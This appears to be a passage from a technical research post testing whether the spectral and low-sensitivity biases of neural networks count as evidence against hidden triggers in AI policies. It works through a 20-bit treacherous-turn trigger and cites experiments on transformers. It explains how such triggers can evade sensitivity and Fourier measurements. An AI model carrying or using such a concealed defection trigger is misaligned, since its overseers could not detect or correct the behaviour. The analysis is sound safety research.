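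Taken as a whole, the toy policy f is an extremely low-frequency function. It also meets the definition of low frequency in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, since its output changes very little, on average, as its input changes. A bias against high-frequency functions, applied to f itself, therefore gives almost no reason to expect g instead.

A better version of the argument concerns the difference between the two policies. With a constant base policy, this difference has an average degree of 10, and the level inequalities guarantee that no rare trigger set can put most of the difference's weight on the lowest degrees. If training first produces g, it would then have to add the kind of component that networks learn last to turn g into f. If nothing in the data rewards this component, there is no obvious reason training would add it.

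I think this is a reasonable argument against one route to a hidden trigger, in which training finds g and then adds an unrewarded exception. It is weaker against a network that arrives at f another way, for example because the mechanism behind its good behavior in training produces different behavior under conditions absent from training. Such a network never has to learn the difference between f and g as a separate target. The two policies have the same training loss throughout, and experiments on the speed of fitting do not measure which one a network ends up with. A rule that always selected the *min-degree interpolator*, the fitting function with the least high-degree weight, would give g here, but the experiments above do not show that networks follow such a rule.

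Useful exceptions have the same spectrum as harmful ones. Suppose one input in a million contains a certain dangerous request, identified by 20 bits, and a well-behaved policy refuses only that request. If +1 stands for complying and −1 for refusing, this policy is mathematically identical to f. A bias strong enough to rule out the trigger regardless of the data would also rule out the refusal. Developers can reward the refusal in training, but then the training data, rather than the bias, determine which exception appears.

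Belrose and Pope might reply that scheming involves a dramatic change in response to subtle cues, but frequency does not measure how much a change matters to people. In the two-output model, every switch from +1 to −1 has the same size. With richer outputs, a treacherous turn could be numerically larger. If the mean square of the change on the trigger set were M instead of 4, the bound 2√p would become √(pM), and the argument would work only if M were large enough to offset the rarity of the trigger. The image classifiers also suggest that sharp changes between nearby inputs are compatible with good training, and even typical of it, when the task requires them.

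### The choice of coordinates

All of these degrees describe the final output as a function of the raw input bits. A different choice of input or output variables can make the same trigger look much simpler.

Most networks compute a numerical score before producing an output. Suppose the score is 19.5 minus the number of trigger bits that have their specified values, and the policy cooperates when the score is positive. The score is −0.5 on triggered strings and at least 0.5 on all others, so this policy is exactly f. But the score is a sum of contributions from separate bits, so all of its non-constant weight is at degree 1. A network could therefore have a strong bias toward low-degree scores and still implement the 20-bit trigger. This affects how to interpret the experiments, because Rahaman and colleagues measured the spectrum of a network's numerical output and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues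 measured changes in its output probabilities.

A similar thing happens inside a network. Suppose an early layer computes a feature u that is −1 when the trigger condition holds and +1 otherwise. Then f = u × g. If g is constant, f copies u, and if g is a more complicated function of other features, multiplying by u raises its degree by at most 1. Computing u from raw bits may take many steps, but a network could already compute it for other reasons. For example, a model that tracks the date to answer ordinary questions already computes most of what a date trigger requires.

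This does not make f a lower-degree function of the raw input. Someone who believes that the bias acts on the complete input-output function can reasonably ignore how easily later layers could use u. But on the raw input, the bound of 2√p applies, and the change is tiny. Measuring the switch in isolation shows its high degree, but then it is fair to ask why it should be measured on the raw bits.

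Rahaman and colleagues showed experimentally that coordinates affect learning. They placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and made the target oscillate along the curve. With more petals, the network learned high frequencies more easily. The curve winds back and forth, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary rapidly along the curve. In one case, two networks with different starting weights learned a target of frequency 200 on a 20-petal curve almost perfectly, but their outputs differed substantially away from the curve.

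Real inputs such as text and images also occupy a small and complicated part of the input space. A change of behavior that is abrupt along the natural variation of the data could be gradual in the coordinates that the network receives, and a gradual change could be abrupt. The experiment therefore shows that the abruptness people perceive is a poor guide to frequency, but not that a treacherous turn is low-frequency.

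Hong and colleagues point out that the number of data points needed to tell ordinary Fourier frequencies apart grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Following Rahaman and colleagues, they instead take patterns on the data points themselves and rank them by how much of each remains after averaging over similar points. A pattern that averaging quickly removes counts as high-frequency.

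This substitute depends only on a function's values on the data. If no training input meets the trigger condition, f and g have the same values there, and so the same spectrum. Even measuring the whole spectrum without error would give no information about whether the network had learned the trigger.

### What low-degree learning guarantees permit

Low-degree functions are easier to learn in a precise sense, which might suggest a way to rule out hidden triggers. The classic result, from Linial, Mansour and Nisan's 1993 paper on constant-depth circuits, is a learning algorithm for when the target policy f has little weight above degree k. The algorithm draws m random strings with their correct outputs, estimates every coefficient of degree at most k by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over the sample, adds the estimated components, and outputs the sign of the sum.

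Wherever the sum has the wrong sign, it differs from the true output by at least 1. The share of errors is therefore at most the mean squared difference. By Parseval, this equals the omitted weight plus the sum of the squared errors in the estimated coefficients. With M coefficients and m examples, that sum is at most M/m on average. Given enough examples, the share of errors is therefore at most ε above the omitted weight, for any ε > 0.

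Linial, Mansour and Nisan showed that circuits of AND and OR gates with few layers have nearly all their weight at fairly low degrees, so the method works for them. The 20-bit trigger is a single AND gate, so it belongs to this class of simple functions, even though most of its small weight lies above degree 5.

The guarantee allows the learned policy to be wrong on any share ε of inputs. If the target is g, a learner that returns f has error rate p, which satisfies the guarantee when p is at most ε. Conversely, a learner whose target is f may return g and miss the trigger. At ε = 1%, the guarantee permits triggers about 10,000 times as common as the one in the running example. Any other mistakes the learned policy makes also count toward ε, so they make the largest permitted trigger frequency somewhat smaller than ε.

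A smaller ε would eventually exclude the trigger. With 100 bits there are about 79 million parities of degree 5 or less. If the target has no weight above degree 5, bringing the expected-error bound M/m down to 2⁻²⁰ takes about 83 trillion random examples. On average, about 79 million of those examples would contain the trigger and be labeled with the correct behavior.

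## The evidence for a low-sensitivity bias, applied to rare triggers

A bias toward low average sensitivity counts against the 20-bit trigger only if it distinguishes the trigger's average sensitivity of 0.00004 from the 0 of a policy that never changes its output. There is good evidence that transformers, the networks behind current language models, favor functions of low sensitivity. But the experiments measure much larger differences in sensitivity, and the theorems either allow the trigger or exclude every policy that ever changes its output. Noise in the training inputs can count against the trigger, however, because with enough noise a model predicts better by ignoring the trigger.

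### Transformers with random weights

Bhattamishra and colleagues first drew random weights for untrained transformers and estimated the average sensitivity of the function each network computed. They did the same for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. They drew between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration and mostly used input strings of 20 bits.

Their scale divides average sensitivity by input length, and a function picked at random from all Boolean functions scores about 0.5 on it. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' scores clustered near 0 much more than the LSTMs' did. With the smaller initial weights that are standard, both types scored low, and transformers still scored lower.

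A Bayesian argument connects the untrained networks to trained ones. If someone drew random networks until one fitted the training data, the probability of ending with a particular fitting function would be proportional to how often random weights produce it. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite work by Mingard and colleagues in which ordinary training reached functions with roughly these probabilities. If the training data contain no triggered input, the triggered policy f and the always-cooperate policy g both fit, and the odds between them would be the ratio of their frequencies among random networks.

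This ratio can't be read from the measured distribution of sensitivities. f has a normalized sensitivity of 0.0000004, so f and g belong in the same bar of any histogram. The bar's height is the combined frequency of all the functions in it. There is only one always-cooperate policy, but about 5.6 × 10²⁶ policies defect on some 20-bit trigger. A tall bar near 0 could consist almost entirely of constant functions, or it could include a large share of functions with rare exceptions.

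### Random labels and flipped labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, using 20 such datasets and 100 runs for each architecture. Average sensitivity rose during training in both architectures. By the time the networks fitted every label, the transformers had much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

A learner that simply minimized average sensitivity could fit random labels by cooperating on every string except the 500 or so labeled "defect", which would give it a policy with about 500 rare triggers. Random 40-bit strings are almost never neighbors, so each exception has 40 boundary edges, and the policy's average sensitivity is 2 × 500 × 40 / 2⁴⁰, or about 0.00000004. The transformers evidently didn't learn this policy, because their measured sensitivity rose instead of staying at practically 0. Their bias must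 therefore involve something besides average sensitivity. This other factor might count against rare triggers, but it can't be identified from measurements of average sensitivity.

Another experiment provides evidence closer to what Belrose and Pope's argument requires. Models were trained to compute the parity of 4 bits out of 40, with between 5% and 20% of the training labels flipped. Transformers reached perfect accuracy on clean validation data, while their training accuracy leveled off at the share of labels that were correct. They had learned the rule without fitting the flipped labels, even though fitting them would have reduced the training loss. LSTMs fitted the training data, including the flipped labels, and did no better than chance on new strings. In some cases, the transformers also began to fit the flipped labels after much longer training.

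Average sensitivity doesn't explain this resistance either. If 3,000 of 30,000 labels are wrong, fitting them as isolated exceptions adds at most 0.0000002 to average sensitivity. The cause may be that 3,000 unrelated strings are hard to memorize. If so, the result is weak evidence about a 20-bit trigger, which is a single rule. Bhattamishra and colleagues write that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain how transformers learn sparse parities.

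They also report two results that went against their hypothesis. On similar tasks with strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well. On two sentiment-classification datasets, transformers did not consistently end up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

### Sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin offer a theoretical reason for the bias. A transformer moves information between positions by attention, which takes weighted averages. In an average over n positions, a single bit typically has an effect of order 1/n, so each bit matters less as the input gets longer. *Layer normalization* can restore the effect. It subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides by the standard deviation, so when the standard deviation is tiny, small differences become large.

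A transformer with bounded weights needs this amplification to compute parity on long strings. The amplification requires a tiny standard deviation, which occurs only when the activations are nearly equal. A small random change to the weights usually moves the activations further apart, so most nearby weight settings compute a much less sensitive function.

Hahn and Rofin express this through *sharpness*, the mean squared change in the output, over random strings, when the weights move a small distance ρ in a random direction. For a transformer with L layers, width d greater than 12L and outputs of +1 or −1, they prove that

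lim(ρ→0) liminf(n→∞) sharpness ≥ liminf(n→∞) (average sensitivity / n) − L exp(−Ω(d)).

The last term is small for wide networks. For parity, average sensitivity divided by n is 1, so arbitrarily small changes to the weights ruin the output on sufficiently long strings. If gradient-based training tends to find flatter minima, as some research suggests, it will tend not to learn parity.

For the 20-bit trigger, this ratio falls to 0 as n grows, so the theorem gives no positive lower bound on sharpness. The 2np bound implies that a trigger of any shape can raise the ratio by at most 2p above the base policy's ratio.

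Hahn and Rofin also prove a version for individual inputs, under which a highly sensitive string requires strong amplification at that string or its neighbors. This version could apply to triggered strings, which have sensitivity 20, but it allows exceptions for a share H/n² of all strings, where H is the number of attention heads, the units that compute the averages. At n = 100, that share is at least 1 in 10,000. Only about 1 string in 50,000 has any sensitivity under f, so all the sensitive strings could be exceptions. For longer strings, the permitted share shrinks, but so does the required amplification, because the bound divides sensitivity by a little more than √n.

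The experiments used transformers trained on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten runs for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with string length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, copying the first bit and taking the mean of the bits.

The obstacle also disappears when a model writes out intermediate steps. To compute parity this way, the model combines the running result with one new bit at a time, and each step has bounded sensitivity. With these steps, sharpness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits. A trigger that requires a highly sensitive check of the entire input could therefore still be easy for a model that does the check in steps.

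### A test on all 1,024 strings

Hahn and Rofin tested the link between sharpness and generalization by training transformers on random functions of 10-bit strings, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Each trained transformer's labels for all 1,024 strings defined a new function, which combined the training labels with the network's predictions for the other strings. These new functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and their sensitivity was lowest when the transformers had trained on the fewest strings.

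To compare sharpness, they trained fresh transformers on the complete tables of the original and the new functions. The transformers trained on the new functions reached flatter minima. They averaged the results over 10 random functions, 10 training sets for each function and size, and 5 fresh transformers for each new function.

This is direct evidence of a bias in how transformers fill in missing labels. However, the rarest possible trigger on 10 bits is a single string, with p = 1/1,024. That is about a thousand times as common as the trigger in the running example. Changing the output on one string changes average sensitivity by at most 0.02, whereas a random function on 10 bits has an average sensitivity of about 5. A network could lower sensitivity across hundreds of unseen strings and still defect on one of them, with almost no effect on the reported average.

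Inputs must be at least 20 bits long for a trigger to be as rare as one in a million. There are only 1,048,576 strings of that length, so it is still possible to check them all. The check would have to look for individual exceptions, because a single exception would barely change an average over all the strings.

### Counting the insensitive inputs

Functions with similar averages can distribute their sensitivity very differently, so Kövér and colleagues study how many strings have sensitivity 0, how many have sensitivity 1, and so on. Their main theorem concerns a transformer with L layers and width D whose weights come uniformly at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for every sufficiently large length N, at least

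N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings have sensitivity 0. Almost every transformer therefore fails, at large lengths, to compute a function that has fewer such strings.

Parity and a policy that copies one bit have no strings with sensitivity 0, so the theorem excludes both. It doesn't exclude majority, which has sensitivity 0 on most strings, even though majority has a higher average sensitivity than copying a bit.

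In the running example, only about 0.002% of strings have nonzero sensitivity, which leaves about 1.27 × 10³⁰ with sensitivity 0. For a transformer with two layers and a width of 64, the theorem's formula requires about 3 × 10²¹ such strings at N = 100, so f has roughly 400 million times as many as it needs. Every other one-in-a-million trigger on a constant base policy also meets this requirement, because only triggered strings and their neighbors can have nonzero sensitivity, and together they make up at most about 0.01% of all strings.

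These figures are only illustrative, because the length at which the theorem begins to hold is unspecified. Hahn and Rofin quote a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for the language model LLaMa 7B. With those dimensions, the formula exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches about 535.

Adding a hidden condition can even turn a policy that fails this criterion into one that passes. For example, a policy might copy one bit, except that it always defects when 20 other bits have specified values. A triggered string whose copied bit already calls for defection then has sensitivity 0. Flipping the copied bit leaves the trigger on, so the policy still defects. Flipping a trigger bit turns the trigger off, but the policy then copies a bit that calls for defection. The remaining bits have no effect. At 100 bits there are 2⁷⁹ such strings, or about 6 × 10²³, which is enough for the two-layer transformer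 above. The theorem therefore excludes plain copying at large lengths but not copying with a hidden override.

That calls for care in applying the theorem, but it isn't evidence that we should expect hidden overrides. Kövér and colleagues do not know whether a function is learnable because it has many insensitive strings, and in their experiments transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at moderate lengths. They also measured the sensitivities of random transformers under four initialization schemes and found them heavily concentrated at 0, a tendency that persisted after training. The policy f fits that pattern closely, since its sensitivity is 0 on 99.998% of strings.

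### Layer normalization with a positive constant

The theorem above assumes pure layer normalization, in which the divisor can be arbitrarily close to 0. Software normally prevents this by adding a small positive constant ε to the variance. Each layer can then amplify a difference by only a bounded amount, so flipping one bit changes the transformer's final score by at most a constant divided by N, which is a much stronger result than the theorem.

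Kövér and colleagues require a transformer to separate its two outputs by a fixed margin. If flipping a bit changes the correct output, the score has to cross that margin, which becomes impossible once the input length N is large enough. A single sensitive string causes this failure, however rare it is. A transformer with fixed weights therefore can't compute any non-constant function on long enough inputs.

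This excludes the 20-bit trigger and would exclude a trigger with any other probability, but it excludes majority, copying a bit and refusing a rare dangerous request in the same way. It leaves only "always cooperate" and "always defect". Because it rules out every useful policy, it can't explain why training would keep the useful ones and drop the trigger.

The lengths at which the theorem guarantees failure may also be enormous. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and 32 layers, the proof's bound on total amplification is about 10⁸⁰. Trained transformers clearly compute non-constant functions at the lengths people use, so those lengths must be below the point of guaranteed failure. Below that point, the theorem gives no reason to prefer g over f.

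### When noise removes a trigger

*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when training inputs contain errors. Each example starts as a random string x with its correct label f(x). Noise then flips each bit of x with probability q, and the network receives the noisy string z with the original label. For each z, the most accurate predictor gives the more likely label, which isn't always f(z).

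For the 20-bit trigger, suppose that all 20 trigger bits of z have their specified values. The original string was triggered only if the noise left all 20 unchanged, which has probability (1 − q)²⁰. Defecting on z is the better guess when

(1 − q)²⁰ > 1/2, or q < 1 − 2^(−1/20) ≈ 3.4%.

If any trigger bit of z is wrong, the probability that the original string was triggered is well below one half, so "cooperate" is the better prediction. The best predictor is therefore f when q is below 3.4% and "always cooperate" when q is above 3.4%.

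With k trigger bits, the limit is about 0.69/k, or 1.7% for the 40-bit trigger. Noise therefore works against more selective triggers, while a preference for low average sensitivity slightly favors them.

However, dropping the trigger improves accuracy very little. Always cooperating is wrong with probability p. Using f is wrong when exactly one of x and z is triggered, which has probability 2p(1 − (1 − q)²⁰). At q = 5% that is about 1.28p, so dropping the trigger avoids roughly one error per 3.7 million predictions. A training set of 100,000 examples would rarely contain even one that helps choose between the two rules, and the network's own bias would then matter more than the noise.

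Peters and colleagues tested which function transformers learn when two are almost equally accurate. They chose a function that depends on 8 bits and outputs 1 when exactly three or four of them are 1, then flipped each bit with probability 20%. The best predictor for the noisy data also outputs 1 when only two of the bits are 1. It is barely more accurate than the original function, but its average sensitivity is about 2.6 instead of 3.5. Transformers converged to this less sensitive function. When the loss included a carefully tuned term that rewarded sensitivity, they learned the original function instead.

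So a preference for low sensitivity can decide between two functions of nearly equal accuracy. But the difference in sensitivity was about 0.9 in that experiment and is 0.00004 for the 20-bit trigger, which is more than 20,000 times smaller.

In a broader test, Peters and colleagues trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on a few of 10 bits, with noise rates of up to 30%. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy data but often failed to learn the original function, especially when the best predictor was much less sensitive than that function. At noise rates below about 10%, the best predictor was usually the original function. They caution that natural datasets may not contain the relatively high noise rates that many of these effects require, and that other kinds of noise could behave differently.

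In all of these cases, the labels favor the original function. If every label is "cooperate", always cooperating is the best predictor at any noise level, but noise can still matter by creating triggered inputs. Suppose every date in the training data differs from the trigger month in exactly two of the 20 bits. With q = 3%, noise produces the trigger month in about 0.05% of the examples, or around 50 in 100,000, all labeled "cooperate", which would give the network direct evidence against defecting on the trigger. If the dates differ in ten bits, noise produces it less than once in 10¹⁵ examples.

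### Noise stability and language models

In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026) argue that average sensitivity is the wrong measure of simplicity for transformers, because it is hard to extend to real-valued inputs and doesn't explain why the outputs of language models depend mostly on a few tokens. They propose *noise stability*, the average product of a function's outputs on an input and on a copy with noise applied to every position at once.

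The probability of disagreement calculated above gives f a noise stability of 1 − 4p(1 − (1 − q)²⁰). This is at least 1 − 4p, or 0.999996, while always cooperating has a noise stability of exactly 1. For other base policies, adding a trigger changes noise stability by at most 4p. Haris and colleagues also train networks with a term that rewards noise stability. They report that this reduced the training needed to generalize by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-token prediction, but such a term would barely distinguish f from g.

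They also apply their measures to language models. For 256-token inputs, noise stability gives upper bounds on the share of Fourier weight from about degree 15 upward. The bounds are 0.0005 for GPT-2, about 0.016 for Gemma, and 0.02 for BERT and RoBERTa. The 20-bit trigger's entire non-constant weight is 0.000004, less than a hundredth of the smallest bound, so a model could meet any of these bounds and still contain such a trigger.

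Only 5 to 10 of the 256 tokens had a large influence on the output, and the first and last tokens had the most. Looking for influential positions would be a poor way to find a rare trigger, because flipping a given trigger bit in the running example changes the output on only about one string in 500,000. On a triggered string, however, flipping any one of the 20 trigger bits changes the output.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measure how much random changes to individual tokens affect a model's output. They report lower sensitivity for transformers than for LSTMs and several other architectures, across vision and language tasks. This result is broader than Bhattamishra and colleagues' mixed findings on sentiment data. Vasudeva and colleagues also connect low sensitivity with greater robustness and flatter minima, in line with Hahn and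 Rofin's theory.

These comparisons make it more plausible that the bias extends beyond bit strings. But they compare architectures, and a transformer could be less sensitive than an LSTM whether or not it had a rare trigger. If neither the test inputs nor their altered copies meet the trigger condition, f and g have exactly the same measured sensitivity.

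## How a trained network behaves on inputs it never saw

If training never includes a triggered input, the triggered policy f and the base policy g fit the data equally well, and even a small difference in complexity could decide which one a network learns. This is the strongest case for using the frequency findings as evidence against hidden triggers. When a whole region of inputs is missing from training, transformers often learn the lowest-degree function that fits the inputs they did see. This tends to remove exceptions that have no support in the training data, but it also makes the network wrong on some of the missing inputs.

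### Small costs and tie-breaking costs

How much the trigger's 0.00004 of average sensitivity matters depends on what training does with such a cost.

If each extra unit of average sensitivity halves the chance of learning a policy, training is only slightly more likely to produce g than f, as before. But if training always produces the least sensitive policy that fits the data, it produces g every time, however small the difference in sensitivity.

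Some training procedures work in the second way. One example is gradient descent on squared error, starting with all weights at zero, for a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. If many settings of the weights fit the data, gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, even if another setting's sum is only slightly larger.

### The min-degree interpolator

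In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) withhold a set of inputs, train a network on all the others until it fits them, and then examine its outputs on the withheld set. Because the training data don't determine those outputs, the outputs reveal the bias of the architecture and its training.

Here each bit is +1 or −1, so a parity is a product of bits. The *degree profile* of a function lists its Fourier weight at each degree, from the highest degree down. Of two functions with different profiles, the one with less weight at the highest degree where they differ has the lower profile, regardless of their weights at lower degrees. For example, the majority of three bits is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, so its profile is 1/4 at degree 3, 0 at degree 2, 3/4 at degree 1 and 0 at degree 0.

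The *min-degree interpolator* is the function with the lowest degree profile among those that fit the training data. Its values can be any real numbers, and a positive value counts as cooperation. It is unique, because if two different functions shared the lowest profile, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile.

In the 100-bit example, f has a weight of 2⁻³⁸ at degree 20, or about 4 × 10⁻¹², and g has none. If the training data contain no triggered input, this weight is enough to rule out f under the min-degree rule.

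### Two rules with the same missing corner

Suppose no training input has x₁ = x₂ = −1. The expression (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is then 0 on every training input and 4 on every input with x₁ = x₂ = −1. Adding any multiple of it to a policy leaves the training loss unchanged, even if the multiple varies with the other bits.

Let the base policy be x₃, and let the trigger reverse it on the missing corner. The triggered policy is

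f = x₃ − x₃(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/2 = (x₃ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The function with the trigger has a quarter of its weight at degree 3 and half at degree 2, while x₃ has all its weight at degree 1. The min-degree interpolator is x₃, which does not include the trigger.

Now suppose the developers want the policy x₁x₂, which cooperates when the two bits agree. On the three combinations that occur in training, x₁ + x₂ − 1 gives the same answers:

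| x₁ | x₂ | Wanted: x₁x₂ | Min-degree: x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (never seen) | +1 | −3 |

The sum has degree 1 and the product has degree 2, so the min-degree rule selects the sum. On the missing corner, the sum is −3 where the developers wanted +1, so the policy defects where it should cooperate.

Restricting outputs to +1 and −1 would not fix this. The policy that defects on the missing corner would then be (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ − 1)/2, which has only a quarter of its weight at degree 2, while x₁x₂ has all of its weight there.

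The same bias removed an unrewarded exception in the first example and created an error in the second. In the second example, the learned policy matches the wanted one throughout training and departs from it on exactly the inputs that training left out. This can happen without a hidden goal, but the behavior still fits the definition of a triggered policy, with x₁x₂ as the base. So the bias is a reason to expect that training won't add an exception to a rule that is already the simplest fit, but it doesn't guarantee the wanted behavior on unseen inputs in general.

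No other bias could give that assurance for every rule. If the developers had wanted cooperation only when both bits are +1, the training data would have been the same, and defecting on the missing corner would have been correct. More generally, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* that when training covers only a lower-dimensional part of the input space, any two functions that agree on that part have the same total error across all the targets that the data allow.

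### Which triggers the rule removes

Suppose the missing inputs are exactly the trigger set, and the trigger requires k bits to have specified values. Any change confined to that set is a product of k factors of the form (1 ± xᵢ), multiplied by some function of the other bits. When we multiply this out, every term of highest degree contains all k trigger bits.

If the base policy has no term that contains all k trigger bits, the terms that a change adds have nothing to cancel. Every change then raises the degree profile, so the min-degree interpolator is exactly the base policy. If the base policy has such a term, some change cancels it, and the min-degree interpolator includes that change.

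For the 20-bit trigger, the rule therefore recovers every base policy of degree below 20, and many of higher degree. It fails if the base policy is the parity of the same 20 bits, giving −1,048,575 times the wanted value on the trigger set. The −3 in the table is the same effect with two bits.

All this assumes that training covers every input outside the trigger set, which real datasets never do. A hundred-bit input has 166,751 parities of degree 3 or less, which is almost certainly enough to fit any labels on 100,000 random strings. The min-degree interpolator for such a sample would therefore have degree at most 3, whatever the base policy. If every label is "cooperate", the interpolator is still the constant policy g, which cooperates on the trigger inputs too. But if the task needs terms of higher degree, a strict min-degree rule would get many ordinary unseen inputs wrong as well as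 the rare ones. The results of Abbe and colleagues mostly concern targets that depend on only a few bits, where a moderate sample can cover every combination of those bits.

Degree also doesn't settle some ties. If x₃ and x₄ are equal on every training input and the label is their common value, the min-degree interpolator is (x₃ + x₄)/2. When the two bits disagree, it outputs 0, which favors neither label. There was a similar tie in the classifier example from Hubinger's talk, where color and shape always agreed in training. The classifier followed color, so something other than degree must have broken the tie.

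### Where the rule is proved and where it is only observed

The main proof concerns the *random features model*, a network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. Abbe and colleagues prove that gradient descent, starting with the output weights at zero, approaches the min-degree interpolator as the number of hidden units grows, followed by the number of input bits d. The proof requires that the target depend on a fixed number of bits and that the activation function meet a technical condition.

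In this model, the mean squared coefficient of a degree-k parity in a hidden unit is of order d⁻ᵏ, so building a high-degree function takes large output weights. Gradient descent finds the smallest weights that fit. Up to constant factors, it therefore minimizes

Σ d^|S| f̂(S)²

over the functions that fit the data. When d is large, each extra degree multiplies the price of a unit of weight so much that the minimizer uses a lower-degree alternative wherever one exists.

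The rule holds only approximately at finite d. In the x₁x₂ example, every function of the two bits that fits the training data has the form (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + αx₁x₂, and Abbe and colleagues call α the *leakage*. If we ignore constant factors, the minimum is at α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)², which is about 0.12 for 15 bits and 0.02 for 100.

Under the formula, even a term with a tiny weight can carry a large penalty. The trigger's degree-20 term has a weight of only 4 × 10⁻¹², but at d = 100 the multiplier is 10⁴⁰, so the penalty is more than 10²⁸, compared with 1 for always cooperating. This is a rough extrapolation, because the theorem assumes that few bits matter relative to d. If real networks had such penalties, they would avoid the trigger, but a useful refusal that depends on 20 bits would carry just as large a penalty.

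Abbe and colleagues also prove the rule for two kinds of network without nonlinear activations, one with a separate chain of weights for each input bit and one with two fully connected layers. These theorems cover only linear target functions, and only cases where one input bit never changes during training. That bit's influence on the trained network vanishes as the starting weights approach zero. For deeper fully connected linear networks, the same claim is a conjecture.

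For transformers there is experimental evidence but no proof. Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, on all 15-bit strings outside the withheld set. They ran each of three tasks ten times:

- The target was x₁x₂, with the corner x₁ = x₂ = −1 withheld.
- The target was a weighted sum of the three pairwise products of three bits. The withheld half of the strings were those in which the product of the three bits is −1. On the other half, a single bit can replace each pairwise product.
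- The target was the sum of all 15 products of three neighboring bits around a ring. The withheld eighth were the strings in which three particular neighbors are all −1, which allows a degree-2 expression to replace one product.

In all three tasks, the coefficients of the replaceable terms ended close to zero. The transformer had learned almost exactly the min-degree interpolator.

Rotating the bits in the ring task leaves the target unchanged. The transformer still learned the min-degree interpolator, which lacks this symmetry. The transformer's generalization error was 8.14, close to the exact interpolator's mean squared error of 8 over all strings. Abbe and colleagues then added a training term that penalized the network when rearranging the input bits changed its output, and the error fell to 0.95. The term used random strings, some from the withheld region, but not their labels. Developers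 can therefore influence behavior on inputs they can't label if they know some property of the rule they want.

Other architectures followed the rule less closely. A feedforward network with four hidden layers and a very wide two-layer network both learned mixtures of the low-degree and high-degree solutions. Higher learning rates increased the leakage in the feedforward network, but the leakage stayed below one half.

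### Bits that never change during training

A flag that records whether the model has been released has the same value throughout training. The min-degree interpolator ignores every bit that stays constant in training, so it would drop a trigger that depends on the flag, along with any desirable dependence on it.

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier statement of the low-degree hypothesis, gives an example in which a low-degree bias causes wrong answers on unseen inputs. The target function outputs x₂x₃ when x₁ = +1 and x₃x₄ when x₁ = −1. If x₂ is always +1 in training, a low-degree bias replaces x₂x₃ with x₃. The learned function still switches between two rules according to x₁, as it did in training, but it is wrong whenever x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, which is a quarter of all inputs.

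Transformers do not always ignore a constant bit. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention, which most language models use and which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The target was the product of two bits out of 16, and one of the two was always +1 in training. A policy that copied the other bit would produce the same training data, so the experiment also tests whether training adds an unrewarded trigger to a copying rule.

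With position embeddings, which encode where each bit sits, the leakage was at most 0.02 in seven of the eight placements tested and 0.17 in the eighth. Without them, it was 0.55 in one placement and 0.47 in another. In the placement with leakage of 0.55, x₀ was fixed at +1 during training, so no training example rewarded dependence on it. Yet the average learned function was 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁, which depends on x₀ but equals x₁ on every training input. If x₀ changes to −1, the function becomes −0.10x₁, so the output shrinks to a tenth of its size and its sign reverses.

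Random features models with ReLU units have a similar weakness. When x₀ was fixed at +1 in training, one such model gave equal coefficients to x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅. The two terms add together in training but cancel when x₀ is −1.

Another counterexample involves AND, the function behind the 20-bit trigger. In an experiment from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer learned AND from training inputs in which some bits stayed constant. Its behavior on new inputs did not match the min-degree interpolator, which ignores those bits. The paper attributes this to transformers favoring short programs in RASP-L, a small programming language restricted to operations that transformers can learn easily. A program that applies AND to every position can be shorter than one that skips some of them, even though its degree is higher.

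Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case that arises when nearly all the input bits matter. In their test with a four-bit parity and one constant bit, a transformer almost recovered the full parity when the input had no other bits. After they added a few irrelevant bits, it returned to the low-degree solution. If the result carried over to text, it would favor their reading, because inputs to language models contain plenty of material that is irrelevant to any given decision.

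Test inputs can also differ from the training data by being longer, and the RASP-L account predicts behavior on longer inputs fairly well. Transformers trained on counting, which has a short RASP-L program, generalized almost perfectly to twice the training length. Transformers trained on parity did no better than chance on strings at least five tokens longer than those in training. When the models wrote out a running parity, most runs generalized to 50 bits after training on lengths somewhat above 35. Writing out the steps can therefore change how a model behaves on unseen inputs for the same task.

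### Later tests of the min-degree account

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) tests inputs that take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of two values. The min-degree interpolator in one experiment was again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead converged to

(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2,

which has degree 4. Both expressions equal x₁x₂ whenever x₁ or x₂ is 1. At x₁ = x₂ = −1, the learned function gives −1 and the min-degree interpolator gives −3, so both have the wrong sign if the wanted rule is the product. The paper concludes that the transformer's min-degree bias does not extend beyond Boolean inputs. That is a serious limitation for any argument about language models, whose inputs are tokens from large vocabularies.

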